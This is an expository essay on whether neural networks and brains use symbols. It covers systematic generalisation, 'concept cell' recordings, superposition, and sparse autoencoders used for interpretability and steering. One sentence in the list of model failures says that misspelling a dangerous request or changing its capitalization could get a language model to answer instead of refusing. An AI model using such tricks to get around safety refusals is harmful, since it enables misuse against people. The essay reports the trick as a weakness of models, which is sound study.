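Earlier networks often did not combine patterns the way symbols combine. Fodor and Pylyshyn's worry was still justified for networks trained from scratch, which could learn from perfectly systematic examples yet fail on new combinations of the same parts. New architectures alone didn't solve the problem. Larger size helped, according to Griffiths and colleagues, and so did practice at generalising.

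Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a network through meta-learning in a 2023 study. In meta-learning, a network works through many small, related tasks rather than learning one task from one set of examples. Each task has a few examples and some test items that require going beyond them. Researchers then give the network a new task of the same kind. One task might teach that "zup" means a red dot, "lorm" means a blue dot and "zup blick" means three red dots, and then test "lorm blick". If the words change their meanings from task to task, remembering what "blick" meant last time doesn't help, and the network does better by learning how to combine the meanings in the new examples.

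Lake and Baroni tested people and networks on invented languages that combine words by rules. Griffiths and colleagues report that even a small network came to work out and combine the rules more like people do. It also matched the variety of people's answers better than purely symbolic models, because people often take shortcuts that the rules don't allow. A model that always followed the rules would therefore match these people poorly, which weakens the assumption that human thought is as regular as a grammar.

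Large language models get similar practice from ordinary text, since predicting the next word often means picking up a pattern from the preceding ones. They can write a poem in Shakespeare's style that proves there are infinitely many prime numbers, a combination unlikely to appear in their training data. Even with GPT-2, an early and much smaller model, about 67 per cent of the sentences it produced had a grammatical structure that matched no sentence in its training data, and the new sentences generally followed the rules of English. But what models wrote was less reliably true, so combining words grammatically didn't guarantee a sensible combination of ideas.

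Griffiths and colleagues also list failures. Image generators could draw a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square, but they sometimes attached a property to the wrong object, which is the binding problem again. They also had trouble with many properties at once and with rare combinations. Misspelling a dangerous request or changing its capitalization could get a language model to answer it instead of refusing. The examples come from models released by 2025, and later models may not make the same mistakes. People aren't perfectly systematic either. Like language models, they judge a logical argument less accurately when its conclusion conflicts with what they know about the world.

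This evidence undermines Fodor and Pylyshyn's inference from systematic behaviour to classical symbols. They had said that no other explanation was available, but training on systematic material is one, because it can make a network fairly systematic. Still, the behaviour doesn't show that the network lacks symbols, since training may have produced them.

### A division of labour

Griffiths and colleagues propose to settle the dispute with the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between levels of analysis. At the computational level, a scientist asks what problem a system solves and what the ideal solution would be. At the algorithmic level, the scientist asks which representations and processes the system uses to approximate that solution, and at the implementation level, how physical parts carry these out. For example, aerodynamics explains why birds can fly, while feathers and muscles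 explain how they do it.

They propose that symbols belong mainly at the computational level. The grammar of English describes what a speaker has to get right, and a network describes how the speaker approximates it. This would explain why people and models are mostly systematic but sometimes fail, and why rules remain useful for describing both. It would also leave much less reason to think that symbols such as "John" exist as separate items in the head.

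Fodor and Pylyshyn would not accept the division, because they held that symbols correspond to physical structures in the brain and cause what people do. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, who defended a language of thought in 2023, also make a claim about the representations people use, including in vision. Griffiths and colleagues don't claim to have refuted such views, but they think defenders of these views now need new evidence, or a demonstration that networks succeed by implementing symbols.

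The proposal also has a gap in its account of training. The successful networks learned from language, computer code and mathematics, which are all symbolic, and language models learn from trillions of words. A person needs perhaps 10 million to 100 million words, and models trained on that few are much less impressive. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge the gap and call for models that learn from what children see and hear. Animals are a harder case because they get no training on sentences. If Fodor and Pylyshyn are right in their bet about squares and triangles, practice on symbolic material can't fully explain systematic thought.

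### Looking for the variables

To find out whether a network has symbols, researchers have to look at how it arrives at its answers. Griffiths and colleagues describe an example in which a model is given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced the answer to a circuit, a group of attention heads that work together. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that carry information from one position in a text to another. Some heads in the circuit detect that one name has appeared twice, others suppress that name, and others copy a name into the output.

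Because the copying hardly depends on what is copied, the circuit works somewhat like a rule with a variable, "give the name that has not been repeated", where any name can replace "Mary". This is much closer to the classical machine that infers A from "A and B" than to a network with a separate node for each sentence. But an English speaker would follow a different rule. The circuit selects Mary because her name occurs once, and it doesn't need to represent her as the person who receives the drink. Small changes in the sentence's structure can break it. So a model can give the same answer as a system of names and roles while relying on something simpler.

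Other experiments address Fodor and McLaughlin's demand that the parts of a pattern should have effects of their own. Researchers give a model a few examples of words paired with their opposites and extract a pattern of activity called a function vector. When they add this pattern to the model's activity in a new context, the model produces the opposite of whatever word it receives, though nothing in the text tells it to. The pattern is spread over many units and works on "hot" as well as "tall". It represents a relation, roughly the meaning of "opposite", so at least some distributed patterns about the size of a word's meaning can be applied to many different things. Showing that "John" keeps the same pattern whether he loves or is loved would take further experiments.

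Boleda's view that language models combine the symbolic and distributed traditions relies on evidence from grammar. She reviews research suggesting that models encode much of their knowledge of morphosyntax, which covers the forms of words and how they fit together, in a nearly discrete way. One typical distinction is whether a noun is singular or plural. A nearly discrete code isn't necessarily a symbol, because a symbol must also combine with other symbols. A code for the plural would qualify if it were the same for every noun and the model used it in the same way to choose the form of any verb. It would then be a symbol for something smaller than a word, about the size of the ending "-s".

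## Do single neurons stand for single concepts?

A brain or network could most simply keep its concepts distinct by giving each one its own neuron or unit. Hofstadter doubted that the brain does this, and most neuroscientists agree. But researchers have since recorded human neurons that respond to photographs, drawings and the written name of one person, and have found units in artificial networks that respond similarly.

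### A neuron for Halle Berry

The recordings come from people with epilepsy that drugs can't control. Surgeons implant electrodes deep in their brains for about a week to find where the seizures start, and during that time the patients can look at pictures for researchers. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) describes recordings from eight such patients, whose electrodes were in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and helps form long-term memories.

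Each patient first saw about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. The researchers identified the pictures that had produced a response, then returned with three to eight different pictures of each of those people or things. They recorded 993 signals, 343 from single neurons and the rest from small groups of neurons that the electrodes couldn't separate. Only 132 signals showed a clear response to any picture, and these responded on average to 2.8 per cent of the pictures. Fifty-one responded consistently to different pictures of the same person, building, animal or food, although eight of these did so for two people or things.

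One neuron responded to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself, but not to pictures of her with Brad Pitt. Another, in a different patient, responded to photographs and a drawing of the actress Halle Berry, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and her written name. Written letters look nothing like a face, so this neuron can't have been responding to a visual shape. Eight of the 132 signals responded to both pictures and the name of the same person or thing.

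In a third recording, a small group of neurons responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient mistook for the Sydney Opera House. The neurons seem less selective if we go by the buildings themselves, but their response matched what the patient took the pictures to show. We would expect this if the neurons help to represent a concept.

### What a hundred pictures can show

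Nobody has tested these neurons on the thousands of other things the patients can recognise. Suppose a patient can recognise 20,000 things and one neuron responds to 100 of them. If researchers show pictures of 100 of the 20,000 things, chosen at random, the neuron will respond to none of them about 61 per cent of the time, exactly one about 30 per cent of the time, and two or more about 9 per cent of the time. So roughly three in four of the neurons like this that respond at all will seem to stand for a single thing.

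Quian Quiroga and colleagues denied that they had found neurons that each code for only one thing, partly because they had so easily found pictures that made neurons respond. In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues used a larger set of recordings, from 11 patients, to estimate how selective the neurons are. An average session had 42 recorded signals and 88 pictures. If each neuron responded to just one of 20,000 things, researchers would find a responsive neuron in about one session in five. Instead, they found about eight responsive signals per session. The patients knew the people and things in the pictures well, which improves the odds, but probably not by the factor of forty needed to explain the difference.

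Waydo and colleagues concluded that a neuron in this region most likely responds to between 0.2 and 1 per cent of things. If the true figure is 0.54 per cent, one of their best estimates, a familiar person or object activates about 5 million of the region's roughly one billion neurons. An adult recognises perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 things, so each neuron would respond to about 50 to 150 of them. The numbers could be lower, because many neurons near an electrode stay silent throughout a session and are not counted. The neurons might also signal that something is familiar or recent, in which case each might respond to only one or a few of the hundreds of things the memory system is tracking.

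This estimate assumes all the neurons are equally selective. Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, found that this assumption fits later recordings very badly. For the hippocampus, they got a good fit by assuming that 7 per cent of neurons respond to 2.6 per cent of things and the other 93 per cent respond to only 0.1 per cent. With 100 pictures, the smaller group would then make up about two fifths of the neurons that respond to any of them, so the neurons researchers describe are not representative of the whole population. But even a neuron that responds to only 0.1 per cent of things would respond to 20 out of 20,000.

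Some of these neurons respond to several related things. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the Jennifer Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the series *Friends*. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* describes another neuron that responded to aeroplanes and to Leslie Nielsen, who starred in the film *Airplane!*. When researchers repeatedly show a picture that a neuron responds to alongside one that it doesn't, the neuron can start responding to both within hours. Neuroscientists call such neurons concept cells, but a cell that responds to both Aniston and Kudrow might equally stand for *Friends*, or for an evening spent watching it.

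Overlap can also arise by chance. *When shared concept cells support associations* points out that if each concept uses the same fraction of neurons, chosen at random, two unrelated concepts will share that fraction squared. With a fraction of 0.23 per cent and a billion neurons, they would share about 5,300. Some of the neurons that respond to Halle Berry may therefore also respond to things unrelated to her.

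### Two meanings of "local"

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers thinks neuroscientists have dismissed grandmother cells too quickly. On his account, set out in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, a single neuron can code for a familiar person, object or word. The neuron responds most strongly to that one thing and perhaps weakly to similar things, and the brain recognises the thing when the neuron's activity passes a threshold. He cited selective neurons like those in the epilepsy patients as support.

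In *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010), Plaut and McClelland replied that Bowers had confused the question of whether a unit is active for only one thing with the question of whether knowledge of a thing lies in only one unit. They illustrated the difference with an early model of reading, which has units for letters and one unit for each word in its vocabulary. When the model reads "blur", the unit for "blur" becomes active. The unit for "blue" also becomes active, though less strongly, so it responds to more than one word. Yet the knowledge that "time" is a word lies only in the connections of the unit for "time", and without that unit the model can't recognize the word.

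"Local" can therefore describe either activity or knowledge. A neuron's activity is local if it responds to only one thing, and knowledge is local if one neuron's connections carry everything the system knows about that thing. Plaut and McClelland argue that Bowers makes a claim about knowledge but supports it with recordings of activity. A neuron could respond only to Halle Berry even if the knowledge that produces its response lies in the connections of many other neurons.

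Evidence about what happens when neurons are missing would be more relevant. Quian Quiroga and colleagues note that people who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides generally still perceive pictures normally, so what people know about how things look is probably not stored only in the concept cells there. This makes the Halle Berry neuron weaker evidence for Bowers's theory, but it doesn't refute the theory, which also covers neurons in the brain's visual areas.

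Bowers had also suggested that the 50 to 150 things a neuron responds to might all be views of one person. Plaut and McClelland replied that Waydo and colleagues were counting different things, not different views. If each neuron responded to only one thing, and that thing made up at least 0.2 per cent of the things a person knows, the person could know no more than 500 things.

Their main objection concerns which things would have their own neuron. Bowers presumably recognised the toast he ate on a particular morning in February 2009, but he had never seen that piece before and would never see it again, so he can't already have had a neuron for it. Bowers replied that his theory covers only familiar categories. One neuron might stand for tulips in general, while activity at earlier stages of vision makes each tulip look different.

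This answers the worry that there aren't enough neurons for every piece of toast, but it leaves open which categories get a neuron. Someone may need to tell red tulips from yellow ones, or buttered toast from dry, and any limited set of dedicated neurons will miss some distinctions that matter. In a distributed code, the patterns for two kinds of tulip can overlap as much or as little as the person's experience requires. A defender of local codes could propose that every remembered tulip has its own neuron and that all these neurons help to recognise a new tulip. But many neurons would then share the knowledge, and Plaut and McClelland point out that this is no longer a local code.

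The two sides also disagree about what would count as a test. In 2017 Le Chang and Doris Tsao reported that neurons in the face areas of monkeys each responded to one dimension of a fifty-dimensional space of faces, so that about 200 neurons could identify a face. They took this to rule out neurons for individual faces. Bowers objected that the monkeys were looking at human strangers, and nobody expects monkeys to have dedicated neurons for strangers. The objection is fair, but the experiment still shows that a brain can represent individual faces through properties finer than any person's identity.

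### Words, smells and biscuits

More recent recordings make it harder to give one answer for the whole brain. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* describes a neuron in the amygdala that responded to a picture of a banana, the smell of one and the written word "banana". This is very close to a neuron for a word's meaning. Another neuron responded to the picture, smell and written name of liquorice, but also to the smell of anise, which liquorice sweets often contain.

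Other neurons in the medial temporal lobe respond more broadly. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* arranged pictures by their visual features, so that similar pictures lay close together. Of 928 neurons, 106 responded to pictures in one region of this arrangement. A region typically included pictures from 10 to 15 categories, and sometimes only some of the pictures from a category. These neurons seem to respond to visual features that several kinds of object share, and English may have no word for those features.

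Neurons' responses to speech also depend on context. *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution* (2024) reports recordings from the left prefrontal cortex while people listened to sentences and stories. Individual neurons responded selectively to certain word meanings, regardless of how the words sounded, but a neuron's response to a word changed with the sentence around it. The researchers could predict the broad category of a word's meaning from the activity of groups of these neurons. *Linguistic contextualization in the human hippocampus* (Katlowitz, Belanger and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that hippocampal responses to a word reflect the words before it. These responses are more like Smolensky's representation of coffee, which includes part of its context, than like a fixed symbol.

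A study of four people fluent in English and Spanish is even harder to reconcile with one neuron per concept. According to Shafaqna's *Study*, a news report on the research, few neurons in the hippocampus responded to both a word and its translation, although the population as a whole organised meanings in the same way in both languages. A neuron for the concept of a dog should respond to "perro" as well as "dog", just as the Halle Berry neuron responded to her face and her name. Four people is a very small sample, and all of them had learned both languages early, but the result suggests that a concept may be the same across two languages only in the population as a whole.

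Neurons can also specialise in parts of a thought other than its concepts. In *大脑如何构建句子*, the journalist 季 (2026) describes a study that recorded 579 neurons in eight patients during natural conversation. About 9 per cent of the neurons responded to a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, and very few handled both grammar and meaning. SciTechDaily's *Rewriting the Rules* describes another study, in which patients compared pictures after reading a question such as "Bigger?". Some neurons responded to a particular picture, such as a biscuit, regardless of the question, while others responded to the question regardless of the picture, and only a few responded to both.

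The biscuit experiment bears on whether the units of thought are more like words or phrases. With separate neurons for things and questions, the brain doesn't need one for every pairing, but it has to link them. The researchers found signs of such links, since the firing of a picture neuron came to predict the firing of a question neuron a few hundredths of a second later. In this experiment at least, the brain seems to combine reusable parts, which is what Hofstadter wanted symbols to be.

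### Selective units in artificial networks

Researchers can examine every unit in an artificial network, but not every neuron in a brain. Bowers (2017), in *Parallel Distributed Processing Theory in the Age of Deep Networks*, collects many cases in which training produced selective units that nobody had designed. One image network had a unit for lighthouses. Researchers found it by repeatedly adjusting images of random noise to make the unit more active. Most of the resulting images looked like lighthouses. A network trained to produce text had a unit that switched on after an opening quotation mark and off at the closing one.

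Bowers also has an explanation for why some networks learn such units. He and his colleagues trained networks to hold words in short-term memory. Networks that had to recall one word at a time learned distributed codes, while those that had to recall several in sequence learned selective units. Giving each item its own unit avoids the ambiguity that arises when patterns that share units are active together. Bowers thinks the cortex may contain selective neurons for the same reason.

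The experiment shows that the need to hold several things at once can favour selective units, but networks can meet that need in other ways, such as with sparse patterns or Smolensky's tensor products. That need can't be the only cause of selective units, because networks that process one image at a time have also learned them. The units need not be selective for whole words. One unit in Bowers's memory networks responded to words containing the letter "g", so it was a local code for a letter but part of a distributed code for words.

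In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI studied CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. Their paper, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, describes units that closely resemble the Halle Berry neuron. One unit responded to photographs and drawings of the comic-book hero Spider-Man, to an image of the word "spider", and to pictures of spiders. Like the neuron for aeroplanes and Leslie Nielsen, it responded to things that share a name or an association, so "Spider-Man" is only an approximate label for it.

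Other units have no sensible label. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues described a unit that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, in a network trained to classify photographs. Someone who looked only at the pictures that excite it most strongly might see only cats and mislabel it. Interpretability researchers call such a unit polysemantic because it responds to several unrelated things. Plaut and McClelland had already called such neurons "multiplex", giving the example of a neuron in a rat's hippocampus that can mark quite different places in two very similar rooms.

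### Removing a unit

In an artificial network, researchers can also run the test that Plaut and McClelland's distinction calls for. They can remove a unit, or hold its activity at a fixed value, and see what the network can no longer do. Ari Morcos and colleagues did this with image classifiers in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), and found that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much the network's accuracy depended on it. If selective units held most of what a network has learned, removing them should have done more harm than removing units that respond to many classes.

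Overall accuracy can hide the loss of a single class, however. Suppose a network perfectly sorts pictures into 1,000 equally common classes. If removing one unit left it unable to recognise lighthouses but affected nothing else, its accuracy would fall by only a tenth of a percentage point. Bolei Zhou and colleagues therefore looked at classes separately in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). They confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of how much removing it affects overall accuracy. But removing one unit could seriously damage recognition of particular classes, and selectivity predicted that damage well.

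So these networks do use the information their selective units carry, and the units are not accidental. But the classes were only damaged, whereas the reading model lost "time" entirely. A class that survives in part must also depend on other units, which a search for its most selective unit would miss.

If we searched a network unit by unit, we would find some roughly word-sized concepts, such as lighthouses. We would also find the letter "g", quotation marks, and cats mixed with cars, and we couldn't tell from a unit's activity alone which kind of thing we had found. We might miss a concept that the network spreads thinly over many units. To find it, researchers have to look for directions instead of single units.

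## How do researchers recover separate concepts from overlapping activity?

According to the linear representation hypothesis, trained networks represent concepts as directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues divide the hypothesis into three claims. The first is that an activation vector is a sum of directions, each encoding one concept. The second is that a weighted sum of the activity values is enough to measure how strongly a concept is present. The third is that addition along the concept's direction is enough to change that strength.

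On this view, a text about a frozen waterfall produces a vector that is the sum of a waterfall direction, a freezing direction and directions for whatever else the text mentions. The sum alone doesn't record what froze, so the hypothesis leaves the binding problem unsolved. But it does imply that researchers should look for concepts in the form of directions.

### Reading a concept and changing it

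To find the direction of a concept they can already name, researchers collect texts in which the concept appears and texts in which it doesn't. In a method called difference-in-means, they average the activation vectors for each group and subtract the second average from the first. This resembles Pylyshyn's subtraction of an empty cup from a full one, but uses many examples. Features that are equally common in both groups, like the porcelain in the cups, should cancel out. Researchers can instead train a linear probe on the two groups to learn the direction.

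*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a large comparison of such methods, uses the same direction both to detect a concept and to steer a model. Suppose the direction for cold is (0.6, 0.8) and a text produces the activation vector (1, 2). To detect cold, researchers multiply the matching numbers and add the products, which gives a score of 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. To steer the model, they add a multiple of the direction to the activation vector while the model is running. Adding five times the direction changes the vector to (4, 6) and raises the score to 7.2. If the model then starts writing about frost, the direction affects what it writes.

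A successful probe is weaker evidence than steering, because the network may never use what the probe reads, as in Olah's example of a probe for red. Steering tests whether the direction has effects, but it can also mislead. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a problem that Makelov and colleagues identified in 2024.

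Suppose a network has two units. The first is active for texts about France, but later parts of the network don't use it. The second affects the network's answer but is normally inactive. A text about France therefore gives (1, 0), and a text about something else gives (0, 0). A researcher who suspects that the direction (1, 1) represents France takes the first text's component along that direction and copies it into the second text, which changes (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). This activates the second unit, which changes the answer. The network never normally uses this route, yet the experiment seems to have found how it represents France.

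A failed experiment can be just as misleading. A network may use a concept and still give the same answer when researchers remove the concept's direction, because another part of the network does the same job. The evidence that a direction represents a concept is therefore strongest when researchers can use it to read the concept in new examples, the intervention has the predicted effect, and the changed activity resembles activity that occurs naturally.

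### Three concepts in two units

A layer of two units has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can still hold three concepts if their directions overlap. Storing more features than there are units in this way is called superposition.

Let waterfalls have the direction (1, 0), sonatas (−0.5, 0.87) and carburettors (−0.5, −0.87). These directions are 120 degrees apart in a plane. To read a concept, we multiply each number in the activation vector by the matching number in the concept's direction and add the products, as before. When only waterfalls are active, the readings are 1 for waterfalls and −0.5 for each of the others. Many networks use an operation called ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and here removes the interference completely.

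| Active concepts | Readings for waterfall, sonata, carburettor | After clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Waterfall | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Waterfall and sonata | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two concepts are active, each weakens the other by half, and when all three are active, they cancel out. A strong concept can also hide a faint one. If waterfalls are active at full strength and sonatas at 0.4, the reading for sonatas is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which clipping turns into zero.

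The scheme therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that each concept is rarely active. Suppose the three concepts occur independently. If each is active half the time, two or more are active on 57 per cent of the occasions when any is active. If each is active 1 per cent of the time, the figure is about 1 per cent. When waterfalls, sonatas and carburettors appear in different texts, a network loses very little by representing them with overlapping activity.

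Larger layers can store many more concepts. In a layer of 1,000 units, two directions chosen at random are almost at right angles, so an active concept typically changes another's reading by only about 0.03. Suppose the layer stores 100,000 concepts and a concept counts as present when its reading is above one half. With ten concepts active at full strength, the readings for inactive concepts typically differ from zero by about 0.1, and almost none of those concepts will seem present. With 100 active, the typical difference is about 0.3, and more than 5,000 inactive concepts will seem present.

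*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, showed that small networks can learn such arrangements. The researchers trained networks to compress five artificial features into two units and then recover them. When the features were often active, a network kept only the two most important ones, at right angles. When the features were rarely active, it kept all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon. The results show that training can produce superposition when features are rarely active, but not that language models are made of such features, since the researchers designed the features in the experiment.

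### Learning the directions

If a layer holds thousands of overlapping directions, researchers can't collect labelled texts for each one, and they don't know in advance which ones to expect. They can look for them without labels by using a sparse autoencoder. They run a language model on a large body of text and record the activation vectors from one layer, then train the autoencoder to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary that it learns at the same time.

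The first part, the encoder, gives every latent a score, which is a weighted sum of the activity values plus a constant. It clips negative scores to zero:

z = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

Here x is the activation vector, z is the list of latent activities, W₁ contains the encoder's weights and b₁ its constants. The decoder then tries to rebuild the vector. It multiplies each latent's direction by that latent's activity and adds the results, along with another set of constants:

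x̂ = W₂z + b₂

The columns of W₂ are the dictionary. Training adjusts all the weights and constants to make the following quantity small on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is a penalty on activity, weighted by λ. The penalty leads the autoencoder to rebuild each vector from a few latents that fit well, rather than the hundreds it could otherwise use.

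Suppose the encoder and the dictionary both use the directions for waterfalls, sonatas and carburettors, and all the constants are zero. The waterfall vector (1, 0) gets the latent activities (1, 0, 0), and the decoder rebuilds it exactly. The vector for a waterfall and a sonata together, (0.5, 0.87), gets the activities (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the decoder produces a vector only half as long. The same dictionary would have rebuilt the vector perfectly from the activities (1, 1, 0). But the encoder computes one weighted sum for each latent, and no choice of weights gives the right activities for every concept alone and every pair. A slower method that searched for the best activities for each vector separately would find the right ones. A search for a concept can therefore fail even when the dictionary contains it, as Lamsiyah and colleagues' survey points out.

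The penalty also makes latents less active than they should be. If λ is 0.2, the total for the waterfall vector is lowest when its latent has an activity of 0.9, because the small error adds less to the total than the lower activity removes. Later designs avoid this problem. A Top-K autoencoder keeps a fixed number of the highest scores and sets the others to zero. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold for each latent and leaves any score above the threshold unchanged.

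All these designs build in assumptions about concepts. The dictionary usually has many more latents than the layer has units because researchers assume there are many concepts, and they limit the latents' activity because they assume each concept is rarely present. The decoder can only add directions, and each latent always contributes the same one. Smolensky's concept of coffee, which differs between a cup and a can, would fit this scheme badly and might appear as several latents. Bhalla and colleagues argue that many concepts lie along curves, which also fit it badly. An autoencoder describes any activity in terms of separate latents, so finding them is not evidence that the network has separate concepts.

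### From hundreds of units to millions of latents

In 2023 Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic extracted more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 units in a small language model. One of the researchers rated how easy 162 features and units were to interpret, and the features scored much higher. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues, also at Anthropic, trained dictionaries of up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The same year Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of dictionaries of about 16,000 to a million latents each, for its open Gemma 2 models.

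Templeton and colleagues also steered Claude with a latent that was active for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held it at ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, explain how such steering works. The researchers record the part of the activation vector that the autoencoder did not reconstruct. They then set the chosen latent to a new value, decode, and add the missing part back. Without that last step, the model's behaviour might change simply because the reconstruction was poor. The procedure amounts to adding a multiple of one direction to the original vector, as in ordinary steering.

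Judgments from a single rater who knows the purpose of a study are weak evidence that learned directions are easier to understand than units. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Local vs Distributed Representations*, recruited 560 people for a better test with an image network. For each of 80 units, they took the 300 images that activated it most strongly and used matrix factorisation to split the layer's activity on those images into ten directions. They then chose the direction that was most often the strongest. A participant saw nine images that strongly activated the unit or the direction and nine that barely activated it, then had to say which of two new images belonged with the first nine. Guessing would be right half the time.

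People were right 83.5 per cent of the time for directions and 78.8 per cent for units. They might have solved some trials by noticing what the pictures showed, for example that all the weakly activating images were of monkeys. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in which the two sets of images had more similar subjects, and the scores were 85.1 and 76.2 per cent. In a third experiment, which added artificial images designed to activate the unit or direction, the scores were 80.0 and 74.1 per cent. Directions had a larger advantage in the network's deeper layers. Removing a direction also affected the network's output more than removing a unit did, except in the earliest group of layers.

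These differences are consistent but modest, and people did fairly well with single units too. Colin and colleagues also warn that matching pictures is only a loose proxy for understanding. Someone can see that nine pictures go together without knowing what the network is responding to. Since the directions came from matrix factorisation, the study is stronger evidence for learned directions in general than for sparse autoencoders.

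### Tests against simpler methods

If a sparse autoencoder recovers a model's concepts, its latents should be good at detecting concepts and changing them. Wu and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 models with the Gemma Scope dictionaries. They took 500 concepts for each layer from a language model's descriptions of the latents. For each concept, another language model wrote examples, and the simpler methods learned from 144 texts. The detection test included difficult cases where an ambiguous word had the wrong meaning, such as a text that mentions a savings bank when the concept is a river bank.

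The detection score is the chance that a method gives a higher reading to a text with the concept than to a text without it, so guessing scores 0.5. For steering, a language model gave the output three separate ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. A zero on any of these made the overall score zero.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
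| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Latent chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| Latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Light fine-tuning (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |

Much of the autoencoders' poor detection score seems to come from bad descriptions. When the researchers used the labelled texts to choose a latent, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so the dictionary often contained a suitable latent with the wrong description. But counting words did almost as well, which suggests that the test mostly measured how well a method could detect which words a text contained. The linear probe was nearly the best detector but one of the worst ways to steer, which shows that a method can detect a concept well and still be poor at changing it.

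Jørgensen and Hansen thought that better labels would improve steering as well. They used posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they calculated the share of a post's text tokens on which it was active, measured how well that share predicted each tag, and kept the 50 best matches. On several of the site's forums, steering with the chosen latents worked about as well as light fine-tuning had in Wu and colleagues' tests. It worked almost as well when the researchers skipped a step meant to select latents with strong effects on the output. This is good evidence for the linear representation hypothesis, because directions chosen only for their correlation with a topic also steered the model towards that topic.

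Prompting still worked better, though the comparison favors it because engineers train these models to follow instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model. They also scored only concepts for which they had found a well-matched latent, so their result shows what a good latent can do, but not how often a dictionary has one for the concept a researcher wants.

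*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) looked for situations in which latents should have an advantage over ordinary probes. The researchers assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they trained a probe on only the latents whose activity differed most between the two answers. A probe with only 16 or 128 meaningful inputs might learn from fewer examples, or be less affected by mislabelled ones.

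The researchers tested whether adding latent probes to ordinary methods improved results. For each task, they chose the method that did best on practice examples, then scored it on new ones. With plenty of data, the latent probe did best on the practice examples in 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding it slightly lowered average performance on the new examples. Latent probes gave no meaningful benefit when examples were few or when one answer was rare. In direct comparisons, they did no better than an ordinary probe when examples were mislabelled, and often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts.

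In one task, a probe was trained to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences and tested on sentences in another language. The eight latents with the largest differences included one for mentions of living rooms, but also one for objects and materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent made the probe slightly better on the new sentences. The dictionary contained the right concept, but the probe had also used latents that happened to correlate with it in the training data.

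At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in requests unlike those used for training. Linear probes did better than sparse autoencoders and needed little compute. In 2025 the team announced that it was giving fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Newer designs have narrowed the gap only on some tests. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) presents a design that beats earlier autoencoders on SAEBench, a standard set of tests, but improves only marginally on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks.

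Nobody has a list of a real language model's true concepts to check a dictionary against, so *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests methods on artificial activation vectors built from known features. It scores them by F1, which is 1 if a method finds every case and raises no false alarms. On the 4,096 most common features, linear probes scored 0.974 on average, while the best sparse autoencoder reached about 0.88. That is quite good, because the autoencoder didn't have the labels that the probes had.

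But success on artificial data can depend heavily on the settings. Lamsiyah and colleagues report an experiment with 128 known features in which a Top-K autoencoder recovered 98.4 per cent of them when it kept 20 latents active at a time, and 23.4 per cent when it kept 50. With a real model, a researcher has no direct way to tell how many latents to keep active.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

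Researchers often judge a dictionary by how well it rebuilds the activity and how easily a language model can describe its latents. A dictionary should score badly on these measures if the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, the scores were similar to those for trained models.

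A network with random weights still turns different words into different vectors, so a latent can be active for one word, and therefore easy to describe, even if the network does nothing useful with that word. High scores may therefore reflect the structure of the text as much as anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues recommend comparing every result with one from a random network and measuring how abstract the recovered features are.

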